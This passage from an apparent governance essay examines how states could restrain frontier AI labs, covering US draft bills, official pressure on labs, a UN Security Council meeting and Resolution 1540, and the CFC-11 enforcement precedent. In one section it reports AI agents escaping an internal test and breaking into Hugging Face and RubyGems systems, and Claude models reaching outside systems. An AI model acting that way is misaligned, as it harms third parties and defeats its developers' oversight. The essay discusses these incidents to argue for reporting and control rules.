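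In October Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been privately showing lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than a billion dollars in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's controls. Outside evaluators, whom the labs could pay, would have 72 hours after finishing an assessment to report such a risk to the Commerce Department.

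"Imminent" could be a hard test to meet. An evaluator might prove that a model can guide a beginner through making a pathogen without any evidence that somebody is about to try.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to be licensed, but Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves, and one lawyer he quotes expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. To stop a model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that a ban would do to the developer and its users, but would not be required to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market. Both bills would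 override state laws on frontier AI, including those of California and New York. Anthropic's would also prevent state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim grants that the draft improves on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, since it has good rules on labs' security and deals with models that escape containment and with AI that automates AI research. Anthropic defended the draft as sensible policies it had been advocating since June. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that the company would revise the draft after the criticism.

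One argument for requiring a court order is that an official who can block any model can also punish a company for political reasons, as officials had recently done to Anthropic.

### Pressure without a statute

In February 2026 the US Defense Department demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on the mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department labelled the company a risk to the military supply chain. Anthropic sued. A federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures in March, but an appeals court in Washington declined in April to suspend a related designation. Here a host state used its power over a lab to try to loosen restraints the lab had chosen for itself.

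Later in the year, the government reportedly asked two labs to limit their research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a New York Times report from early December about the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. According to the report, the agency had asked both companies some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. Neither the agency nor the companies had publicly confirmed the request.

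VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the government that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. The administration asked them to pause, and it is unclear whether all of them did. VandeHei also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several.

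In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings and tightened the security of their most capable models, and that they would keep their methods secret. They promised stronger safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography, and they plan to move their own systems to newer encryption standards by mid-2027. They did not mention a request to pause or promise to pause. Instead, they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not keep adversaries from making the same discoveries.

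If these reports are right, the American government influenced at least two rival labs within months, faster than any of the laws in the table could have worked, and did so without a statute, a court order or a treaty. But encryption is a special case, because the government's own secrets depend on it and officials feared that China might steal the research. The NSA reportedly wanted further work to continue under its supervision, rather than to keep everyone from having the capability.

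Secret pressure is also of little use to other states. They cannot see what Washington asked for or whether the labs complied, so they cannot count the pressure as proof of due diligence. A later administration could drop it without telling anyone.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, after escaping from an internal test. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports that Hugging Face's investigators counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents were also involved in an incident in May at RubyGems, a site that distributes software. Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

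This was about as easy a case as a host state is likely to get, because no attacker wanted it to happen and the lab was in an American city with the government's full attention. Even so, the public response from authorities was mostly criticism. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. He urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). No regulator is publicly known to have punished OpenAI.

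Gaps in the law may explain part of this. The Commission's powers to enforce the AI Act began a few weeks too late, and New York's law had not yet taken effect. California's law treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it kills or injures someone, although a separate clause covers some models that deceive their developers. American computer-crime law mainly punishes people who break into a system on purpose, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. Both companies are American, so no foreign government had an obvious reason to complain to Washington.

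A rule requiring reports of any escape from a test environment, whether or not it hurt anyone, would have covered the July incident. Regulators might then also have heard about RubyGems in May, two months before the larger break-in.

### The labs ask the Security Council for rules

On 23 September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face spoke to the UN Security Council, in its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which held the presidency that month, had called the meeting after incidents over the summer.

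Sam Altman asked for international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Dario Amodei wanted governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, and to work out how to verify what models can do. He also asked for common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control. Both men promised to slow down when safety required it, but their companies had each released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace.

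Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on the subject, called for governments to license frontier AI. He told the Council that AI agents had done things over the summer that would be crimes if a person did them. The labs have said they would slow down if they could but are trapped in a race, an argument Bengio rejected, saying they can slow down.

The American government refused. ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) quotes President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development or constrain it with a "new global governance structure". He offered allies a share in the technology's benefits instead. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI.

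China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force countries to take sides and against powers seeking "digital hegemony". He urged governments to promote open-source models. This suits the Chinese labs that publish such models, as well as countries that have no frontier lab and don't want to depend on an American one. However, no government could recall the models once they were published.

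Britain took up the companies' request. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain will seek a single set of global standards for safe development when it leads the G20 in 2027. The G20, a forum of large economies, includes both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so either country could weaken the standards or ignore them. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for countries to spend no more than a year developing a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. He can organise talks but cannot make the two main host states accept the outcome.

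At the meeting, the companies asked for rules and the government best placed to impose them declined, a reversal of the usual relationship between regulators and an industry. Critics suspect that the companies' warnings are marketing. Anthropic's draft bill also gives some reason to think that a lab may ask for regulation in general but resist rules that could stop its own models. Whatever the companies' motives, a government that wanted to license frontier labs could now quote the labs' own leaders in support.

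### What a host state gains and loses

In most cross-border disputes, the host state keeps the profits while its neighbours suffer the harm, as with the smelter at Trail. An AI disaster, however, may well start in the host state. The agents that escaped from OpenAI, for example, attacked an American company. A government therefore has a reason to restrain its labs even if it cares nothing for foreigners.

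Suppose strict rules would cost a country's AI industry $10 billion a year but lower the yearly chance of a $2 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The rules would save the country $20 billion a year on average, so they are worth having. Now suppose officials also believe that slower progress would give a rival a military advantage, which they count as a loss of $15 billion a year. The rules then cost $25 billion a year, and the government rejects them. If the rival accepted the same rules, the $15 billion loss would disappear and both countries would be better off with the rules.

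But if officials think the rules would reduce the chance of disaster by only a tenth of a percentage point, the expected saving falls to 2 billion dollars, which is less than the cost to industry alone. The government would then reject the rules even if its rival had already adopted them.

So two beliefs could keep a host state from acting, and a treaty can change only the first. Washington shows signs of both. Trump told the General Assembly that the United States was far ahead of China and would stay there, and according to another ABC News headline from that week, he called fears of AI a "hoax". The officials who reportedly asked for a pause in cryptography research evidently did not think every danger was a hoax. But for them, rivalry with China was a reason for restraint, because China could not steal research that had not been done.

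A state that depends on revenue from its labs may well regulate them, but probably not in ways that would drive them out. California has more to lose than any other American state if the labs move away, and it still passed SB 53 in 2025. But SB 53 mostly requires labs to publish and report information, and the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

Military use is harder to restrain. The AI Act exempts military systems, and China's measures cover services for the public. In the dispute over Claude, the US Defense Department wanted fewer limits than the developer did. An agency that wants a capability for itself is unlikely to ask a lab not to build it, though it may want to keep everyone else from getting it.

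Fear of accidents pushes states toward restraining the labs, and it tends to grow after an accident. Hashim points out that the FRONTIER Act's sponsors first drafted it in June, when far fewer politicians cared about AI safety than did after the summer's incidents. He thinks stronger state laws are now imminent. If another escape did serious damage, officials might raise their estimate of the danger enough to accept the disadvantages of acting alone. That would be a poor way to learn, because the damage might be irreversible.

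### Whether Chinese regulators can restrain favoured firms

Some sceptics doubt that Chinese regulators could carry out an agreement to restrain the country's labs, even if Beijing signed one. Many treaty proposals assume a national regulator independent enough to shut down a powerful company's project. Chinese regulators answer to the Communist Party and work alongside ministries that want Chinese AI to succeed. Local officials also have reasons to protect a successful lab, since their careers depend partly on growth and investment. Anhui province, for example, has long supported the speech-recognition company iFlytek.

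A sceptic can point to China's campaign against air pollution, which began in 2013. Local governments in smoggy provinces such as Hebei protected their factories by under-reporting emissions and disabling monitors. Matters improved after Beijing sent in its own inspectors. A local government might protect an AI lab in the same way, by delaying inspections or helping make a test result look better, and the regulator in Beijing might prefer not to know about it.

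Chinese regulators can arguably control companies without being independent of the Communist Party. In November 2020 Chinese authorities halted the financial company Ant Group's share sale two days before what would have been the largest stock-market listing in history. In 2022 the Cyberspace Administration fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan (1.2 billion dollars), which is 1,200 times the maximum for a single violation in California. China's nuclear safety regulators also work inside the government, and its civil reactors have a good safety record. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects some of its civil nuclear sites. An AI treaty could similarly require competent regulators and outside checks instead of independence. Central inspectors could bypass local officials, as they eventually did with air pollution.

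These examples are good evidence that China's leaders can restrain a company when they want to. The examples are much weaker evidence about a training run that those leaders wanted to hide. Other countries would need their own inspectors or intelligence to find out about one.

American regulators are not fully independent either. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to ask a court to block a model, but the department also promotes American exports. The NSA reportedly vets unreleased models, and it has its own uses for one that can break codes.

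## Resolution 1540 as a model for obliging states to police AI developers

In 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 ordered every member state to pass and enforce laws keeping nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of private hands. A government that doesn't want to restrain private actors can usually refuse to sign a treaty, but this order applied even to states that hadn't joined the treaties on those weapons. The Council adopted the resolution seven months after President George W. Bush asked for it, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention took about twelve years to negotiate. Dangerous AI may spread within months, so a method that can bind every state this quickly is an obvious candidate for dealing with it.

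### The Khan network and the fear of terrorism

In October 2003 Western authorities diverted a ship bound for Libya and found parts for uranium-enrichment centrifuges. A Malaysian factory had made the parts for a network led by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had built up Pakistan's enrichment programme. The network also supplied Iran and North Korea through middlemen and front companies in several countries. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004. The nuclear treaties bound states, but private engineers, brokers and shippers had done much of the network's work. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* describes growing worry at the time about the "privatization of proliferation".

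Khan's known customers were governments, but after the attacks of 11 September 2001 many officials feared that the next customer would be a terrorist group. In the UN Security Council's open debate on the draft resolution (*4950th meeting*, 2004), the British delegate recalled that Osama bin Laden had called obtaining nuclear weapons a duty. Al-Qaeda had also trained recruits to use poisons.

The UN Security Council had a precedent for Resolution 1540 in Resolution 1373, adopted 17 days after the September 11 attacks. That resolution ordered all states to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them shelter. Earlier binding resolutions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but Resolution 1373 made general rules with no end date. Many of these rules came from a 1999 convention on terrorist financing that only four states had ratified before the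 attacks.

The five permanent members negotiated the new draft among themselves before showing it to the other ten. According to the record of the vote, the UN Security Council's *4956th meeting* (2004), the sponsors then revised it three times. China had a reference to interdiction (intercepting suspect shipments) removed. On 28 April 2004 all fifteen members voted in favour.

### What each paragraph requires

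*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) invokes Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets the Council give members binding orders when peace is under threat. The resolution uses "decides" for binding duties and "calls upon" for requests.

Paragraph 1 forbids states from giving any form of support to non-State actors who try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. Paragraph 2 requires each state to adopt and enforce "appropriate effective laws" that prohibit non-State actors from making, possessing, moving or using such weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and people who finance these acts.

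Paragraph 3 requires states to account for the materials and equipment, guard them and police their borders for smuggling. States must also control exports, including goods that only pass through their ports, and check who will finally use them. They must control the related financing and transport too, and penalise violations. If Malaysia and Dubai had enforced such rules in 2003, the factory would have needed a licence to export its centrifuge parts, and port officials in Dubai would have had grounds to stop the parts on their way to Libya.

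Paragraph 4 set up a committee of all fifteen Council members for up to two years and called upon states to send it a first report within six months. Because the call for reports is a request, a state that never reports has arguably broken no rule. Paragraph 5 protects the existing weapons treaties and the agencies that run them. The remaining paragraphs are mostly requests, for instance that states draw up lists of controlled goods, explain the law to industry and help countries that lack money or expertise.

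The resolution does not provide for punishing a state that disobeys. Several governments had feared that its reference to Chapter VII would be used to justify an attack, and the sponsors assured them that any sanctions or use of force would need a separate decision by the Council. Pakistan welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble, which it took to mean that the resolution did not apply to earlier events, such as Khan's sales.

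### Who counts as a non-State actor

The resolution defines a non-State actor as an "individual or entity, not acting under the lawful authority of any State" when it does something the resolution covers. An American company that builds missiles for U.S. nuclear forces is private, but it works under American authority, so paragraph 2 doesn't require the United States to outlaw the company's work.

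A frontier lab with a government licence might fall outside the definition of a non-State actor in the same way. A lawyer could object that acting under a state's authority means acting on its behalf, and that a company selling a chatbot does not do this. But if permission is enough, each licence would exempt a lab from the prohibition, and a government could satisfy paragraph 2 by licensing every lab.

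This matters little for the weapons the Council had in mind, because hardly any company has a lawful reason to make a nerve agent or a bomb. In AI, however, lawful companies do most of the work that could turn out to be dangerous. Paragraph 3 is the better model for these companies because its controls apply to sensitive materials whoever holds them, so even a licensed laboratory has to secure its pathogens.

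### Two decades of paperwork

States were slow to report. Two years after the vote, 129 of the UN's 191 members had sent a first report. By March 2024 the number had reached 185 of 193, and it was unchanged two years later, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a briefing note by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council.

Fewer states have taken further steps. By March 2026, 157 had named a national contact point, an official who deals with the committee. The Stimson Center counts 47 states, about a quarter of the membership, that have submitted a voluntary plan for carrying out the resolution, though the UN's count differs. The center also describes a 2020 survey that reached 105 contact points and got 34 replies. Many of those who replied had trouble with reporting and were unclear about their role. Those who didn't reply may have had greater difficulties,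 or may have been too busy to answer.

The committee has reviewed overall progress several times, most recently in 2022. The 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2023) reported steady progress but noted that differences between obligations, types of weapon and regions complicated implementation. Controls on biological materials have tended to lag behind those on nuclear and chemical ones. One likely reason is that no agency inspects biological sites, whereas the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons inspects chemical ones. Pakistan's ambassador warned in 2004 that biological weapons were the kind terrorists were most likely to acquire.

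The latest briefings suggest that the committee is struggling. On 6 August 2025 its chair, Eloy Alfaro de Alba of Panama, gave the Council its first update since March 2024, according to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025). The United Nations' *9973rd Meeting (AM)*, a press account of the session, reports that he saw considerable progress but called full implementation a long-term task. The committee had still not approved its programme of work for the period ending in January 2026, although more than half of that period had passed.

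In March 2026 the committee had no chair because Council members were still arguing over who would lead which committee. Three of its nine expert posts were vacant. It had taken part in 26 outreach events the year before, and in December it had held its first training course for Latin American and Caribbean contact points since 2016.

### Why the experts wait for an invitation

The committee's Group of Experts, which the Council formally established in 2011, is best placed to say which states are failing. But the experts have no agreed mandate to approach a government that hasn't asked for help. They can't tell a state which of its gaps is the most dangerous, and the committee has no systematic method for assessing risk. States therefore tend to work on whatever they already care about or can most easily get help with.

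The experts' proposals also need the committee's approval under a no-objection procedure, so any one of the fifteen members can block a proposal. If each member independently had a 5 per cent chance of objecting, more than half of all proposals would fail. Security Council Report describes a dispute in which the United States wants the experts to have more freedom and Russia wants the committee to direct them strictly. In November 2025 the American delegation complained that one member's opposition had kept the experts from attending regional meetings.

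The weakness of this arrangement helped the resolution pass. In 2004 France reassured other governments that the committee would decide everything unanimously, and called this their best guarantee that the committee would apply the resolution dispassionately. Many governments might have resisted a committee that could send inspectors or publish a list of offenders.

### Whether the laws changed

The experts record each state's measures in a matrix, a long table with entries for the different duties and types of weapon. A matrix can show that a country has a law against smuggling centrifuge parts, but not whether customs officers inspect shipments. The committee does not treat the matrices as a measure of compliance.

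Some states did change their laws. Pakistan passed an export control act in September 2004. India, which had objected to the resolution, passed a law against private weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Malaysia, where the factory had made Khan's centrifuge parts, adopted its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, days before its prime minister attended a nuclear security summit in Washington.

These laws had other causes besides the resolution. Pakistan was under American pressure over Khan, India wanted civil nuclear cooperation with the United States, and Malaysia was preparing for a summit. The Council's order probably helped ministers defend the laws at home and gave Washington more to cite than its own wishes. But nobody can observe the same countries without the resolution, so its separate effect is hard to measure.

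Stinnett, Early, Horne and Karreth (2011), in *Complying by Denying*, compared national export controls and found that a lack of administrative capacity explained weak controls better than unwillingness did. If this is right, the model laws and training that the committee helps to arrange are sensible remedies. Similar help with AI would be useful to a willing country that lacks a regulator, but it would make much less difference in the United States and China, which could control their labs if they chose to.

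Malaysia's law was written with centrifuges in mind, but it has already been useful for AI. In 2025, officials used it to require permits for American AI chips without waiting for parliament to pass a new law.

### The Council as lawmaker

The Charter gives the Security Council primary responsibility for peace but mentions no power to legislate for the world. India was not on the Council in 2004 and had nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nambiar (2004), in *Letter dated 27 April 2004 from the Permanent Representative of India*, generally supported the draft resolution but protested that the Council was assuming "legislative and treaty-making powers" that the Charter did not envisage. India would not accept duties under treaties it had not joined. Nor would it accept outside rules on matters for its parliament if they conflicted with its constitution, national interests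 or sovereignty.

The ambassador of Pakistan, which was on the Council, said that the fifteen-member body was not representative, and that five of its members kept nuclear weapons and could veto any action against themselves. RFE/RL reported before the vote that he also denied that the threat was imminent and argued that existing treaties dealt with it. The delegate of the Philippines, a co-sponsor, observed that countries with no such weapons would have the same obligations as countries that made them.

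Supporters replied that the law had a gap that urgently needed filling. The weapons treaties were written mainly to restrain governments, and none dealt in enough detail with private groups. Algeria conceded that the Charter gave the Council no mandate to legislate, but accepted the resolution as an exceptional response to a serious threat. France argued that the Council was only setting goals, since each state would choose its own penalties and regulations. More than a quarter of the UN's members had asked to speak in the debate, although most of them had no vote.

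Urgency is a good reason to act before a treaty is ready, but not to give up on negotiating one. New Zealand called the draft resolution "a critical stopgap measure rather than an optimal solution" and wanted treaty talks to begin at once. Pakistan hoped new treaties would soon end the Council's exceptional role. A convention on nuclear terrorism followed in 2005, but no treaty has replaced the resolution as a whole, and the Council has extended the committee, originally set up for two years, until 2032. Governments asked to accept a temporary resolution on AI could reasonably expect it to last just as long.

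### Applying the existing resolution to AI

Some proposals would extend Resolution 1540 to weapons made or delivered with AI's help. Punzi (2024), in *New technologies and AI*, argues that the Security Council should explicitly address AI's influence on the development and spread of weapons of mass destruction, and issue guidelines for applying the new provisions. An autonomous drone built to spread a nerve agent already counts as a means of delivery. But Punzi sees an important gap for AI with both peaceful and harmful uses, because the resolution seems to cover only technology made specifically for weapons.

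Resolution 1540 covers means of delivery only if they are "specially designed" for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, but its definition of related materials is broader. It includes technology that "could be used" to design or produce such weapons, provided that the technology appears in a relevant treaty or arrangement or on a national control list. A government could therefore put a model that designs pathogens on its own list and argue that paragraph 3 obliges it to secure the model and control its export. The ban in paragraph 2 applies to a group that makes a pathogen, whether it learned how from a textbook or a chatbot.

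So the Council could do a good deal about AI-assisted weapons without a new resolution. The committee must complete its next comprehensive review by December 2027 and could use it to ask states how they control models with dangerous biological abilities. Russia or any other member could block the question, but it would be easier to accept than a new duty.

Punzi also suggests that generative AI could become a weapon of mass destruction, for example by spreading falsehoods that destabilise a society. Stretching the term this far would be a mistake. Resolution 1540 passed unanimously partly because its sponsors kept to a narrow target that every government feared, but governments disagree bitterly about what counts as a dangerous falsehood.

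Even on a generous reading, Resolution 1540 does not cover an AI model that shuts down a country's hospitals or one that escapes its developer's control, because neither is a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon. These are two of the main dangers from AI, and covering them would take a new resolution on AI.

### An AI version, clause by clause

The table sets out what such a resolution might contain, following the order of the original as far as possible.

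| Clause | Resolution 1540 | Possible AI version |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | The spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons threatens peace | The uncontrolled spread of AI systems with a listed dangerous ability threatens peace |
| Who is covered | Anyone not acting under a state's lawful authority | Every private developer, host or user, with or without a licence |
| State support | No support for those seeking the weapons | No support or shelter for anyone seeking such a system to cause mass harm |
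| Prohibited conduct | Making, possessing, moving or using the weapons | Training, stealing or publishing a listed system without a licence, or using any AI system to cause mass harm |
| Controlled items | Materials, equipment and technology on treaty or national lists | Models that pass set tests of dangerous ability, their weights, and large clusters of AI chips |
| Licensing | Domestic controls, with the method left to each state | A licence before large training runs and before release, with tests and security for the weights |
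| Exports | Controls on shipping, transit, finance and end users | The same for chips, plus checks on rented compute and on electronic transfers of weights |
| Reporting | A first report within six months | A first report within six months, then yearly, and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Oversight | A committee that acts by consensus | A similar committee, with experts who may question any state uninvited |

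Finding that dangerous AI is a threat to the peace would be the easiest part legally. Article 39 of the Charter lets the Security Council decide what counts as such a threat and does not define the term. In 2014 the Council found that the Ebola epidemic in West Africa was one, though it involved no armed attack. The Council would not have to wait for an AI catastrophe either, since no terrorist group had a nuclear weapon when it adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004. It would still be wise to name particular AI capabilities, because a finding that AI in general threatens peace could justify almost any restriction.

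The second row corrects the problem with lawful authority by preventing a government from exempting its labs through licensing. Labs that met the conditions could still operate. The drafters would have to decide whether to cover a company training a model for an army. Resolution 1540's definition exempts such work, and the major military powers would surely insist on the same exemption for AI.

The rule's 72-hour deadline comes from New York's law. The rule would have required the United States to notify the committee soon after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, if its drafters counted an escape without injuries as serious.

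### No list and no treaty to build on

In 2004 Peru complained that the draft resolution had no list of controlled materials. South Africa warned that states would interpret the text differently, and feared that controls on materials with peaceful uses would burden hospitals, universities and veterinary clinics. But governments could at least borrow lists from the Chemical Weapons Convention and from groups of exporting countries, some of which had been refining theirs for decades.

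There is no comparable list of dangerous AI models. American export law no longer has a category for model weights, and the Wassenaar list exempts published software. A limit on the number of computing operations used in training would be simple to write, but it would become less effective as training becomes more efficient. Tests for dangerous abilities would stay useful longer, but governments would have to agree on the tests, the pass mark and who runs them.

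A committee that needs every member's consent would also be too slow to keep such a list up to date. The 1540 Committee failed for more than half a year to agree on its own work plan, which is longer than open models now lag behind closed ones. The Council could instead specify the abilities of concern in the resolution and let national testing institutes decide which models have them. That would be faster, but an institute might be reluctant to fail its own country's leading lab.

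The lack of AI treaties is a deeper problem. By 2004 most states had already renounced chemical and biological weapons, and most had promised not to acquire nuclear ones. The Security Council required governments to enforce on private actors prohibitions they had largely accepted for themselves. Governments have agreed on no such prohibition for AI, so the Council's fifteen members would be writing the first rule for every state, which would make India's objection much stronger than it was in 2004.

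In Resolution 1373, the Council borrowed from a convention that only four states had ratified. That was enough because other governments had at least negotiated the wording. A finished treaty on AI, open for signature but not yet in force, might serve the same purpose, but negotiating it would take up much of the time that a resolution is supposed to save.

### Companies that sell openly and goods without a crate

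Resolution 1540 assumes that an honest business has no reason to make what it prohibits. But frontier labs sell their models openly, and the same model may help a chemist design a medicine and a terrorist design a poison. A simple ban would stop both, so an AI version of the resolution has to depend on licensing. Licensing requires a regulator that understands the technology, and a reluctant government could call almost any licence adequate under the phrase "appropriate effective laws". According to the Stimson Center, states have disagreed about what "appropriate" means under the original resolution, and sharing model legislation has helped to narrow the differences. The same approach might work for AI among governments that wanted to comply.

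Customs officers can seize a centrifuge part, but they cannot see model weights sent abroad over a network. Resolution 1540 does cover "technology", and Resolution 2325 (2016) encourages states to control intangible transfers, which include files and technical advice. In 2023 a German initiative with the UN brought regulators and universities together to work on guidance for such transfers. The participants emphasised that states need systems for classifying the technology. For AI, it would make more sense for states to put the main duty on whoever holds the weights and to have cloud providers check their customers. Once the weights are published, states no longer have an exporter to license.

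South Africa's ambassador told the UN Security Council in 2004 that a terrorist group would hardly apply for a controlled item in its own name, and would probably use a front company. Stopping the sale would then depend less on whether the item was on a list than on information about its real use, which other countries' intelligence services might have. The same point applies well to rented compute. An AI resolution could require cloud providers in every country to check customers' identities, but a provider in Brazil won't recognise a front company that only the British have heard of. Sharing information about such companies might prevent more harm than another round of national reports.

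### The two vetoes

All five permanent members of the Security Council had reason to vote for Resolution 1540 in 2004, because they kept their own nuclear weapons and the resolution mostly required other countries to tighten their laws. An AI resolution that covered commercial labs would burden the United States and China most, and either could veto it. At the Council's September 2026 meeting on AI, the American government rejected new global controls and China urged governments to promote open-source models.

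Even after adoption, if an American or Chinese lab broke the rules and its government did nothing, the Council would need another vote to impose sanctions, which that government could veto. The government could also block the committee's experts from asking unwelcome questions. Giving the experts a right to act uninvited, as in the last row of the table, would help only if the United States and China both agreed to it in advance.

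A narrower text might pass. The United States and China would both lose if a terrorist group stole a dangerous model or rented the compute to train one, so they might agree to make those acts crimes everywhere and to require checks on cloud customers. This would put pressure on safe havens and give weak states grounds to ask for help. The text would probably have to leave out licensed labs and the publication of model weights in order to pass. The United States and China could then order every other government to police private actors, while deciding for themselves how far to restrain their own labs.

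## What earlier regimes show about making states police private actors

Resolution 1540 has produced many laws and reports, but little evidence of whether private actors changed what they did. Four other regimes, covering a banned industrial gas, money laundering, chemical weapons and ransomware, have left better records. In each, governments promised to control people and firms on their territory. None closely matches AI, but Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that comparisons can help even when the technologies differ greatly, because learning that a policy would fail for AI is useful.

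### A banned gas in the air

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every state has joined, phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. One of them is CFC-11, a gas once used in refrigerators and insulating foam. Developing countries had until 2010 to stop making it, with help from a fund that richer countries pay for. Governments report their own production, and from 2006 the reported total for CFC-11 was close to zero.

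The reports were wrong. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, measured CFC-11 at remote stations and found that after 2012 its concentration fell only about half as fast as before. They calculated that yearly emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown by half, which pointed to a new source in the north. At an observatory in Hawaii, air carrying industrial pollution from East Asia now also contained extra CFC-11. Changes in air circulation could account for up to half of the apparent increase, and old foam was unlikely to be leaking that much faster. The best remaining explanation was that somebody was making the gas illegally.

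These measurements could trace the emissions to a region but not to a factory. *China's first prosecution for rogue ozone killer gases*, by the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, recounts how the group's undercover investigators found 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces using CFC-11 to make foam. The group's explanation, which Yang (2024) reports in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, is that China had tightened its building standards while phasing out a legal substitute for CFC-11, so the substitute became expensive and small foam makers secretly went back to the banned gas.

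At a treaty meeting in July 2018, China's delegation called the group's accusations baseless. Japan hinted that it might pay less into the fund if developing countries were still producing CFC-11, and China had received more from the fund than any other country. Between August and October, Chinese officials inspected 1,172 companies. They found CFC-11 in products from ten of them and discovered two production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. In November China admitted that its monitoring was "extremely weak". It later gave inspectors portable detectors, offered rewards for tips and raised the penalties. Cooling Post, a trade publication, reports that the first prosecution followed an unannounced inspection of a firm that had used 849.5 tonnes, and that the head of the firm went to prison.

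In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the CFC-11 to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China* puts the increase there at around 7,000 tonnes a year. *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) reports that global emissions then fell by 26 per cent between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the increase. Eastern China accounted for about 60 per cent of the decline, though with a wide margin of error. The improvement seems to have held, since *Sustained Decline in CFC-12 Emissions from China* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a lasting fall in CFC-12, which factories usually make together with CFC-11.

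It is less clear how much of this was due to enforcement. The two production sites held CFC-11 equal to less than a quarter of 1 per cent of the yearly increase in emissions, so inspectors either missed most of the producers or scared them into stopping. Emissions of two chemicals associated with making CFC-11 began falling in eastern China a year or two before those of CFC-11, which suggests that production was already declining when the scandal broke. Montzka and colleagues still think enforcement was the probable cause. According to China Daily, the ministry maintained that its campaign had found no large-scale use of CFC-11 in foam. Other governments did not have to rely on the ministry's account of the recovery, because foreign scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air.

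Yang attributes the original failure partly to the structure of the industry. China has about 50 legal producers of ozone-depleting chemicals, and officials inspect them often. But the foam makers were many and small, and inspectors had to test their chemical blends to find the banned gas, so even a government that wanted to comply had trouble policing them.

A similar discrepancy remains unsolved for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that the same treaty now controls. The Scientific Assessment Panel's *SAP Report on HFC-23* estimates that emissions in 2023 exceeded the reported amount by 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes, a gap about as large as the year before. Factories may be destroying less of the gas than they report, or there may be an unknown source. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's members encouraged one another in November 2026 to share data voluntarily, but they could not agree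 on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. Investigators in the CFC-11 case, by contrast, had named companies that China could inspect.

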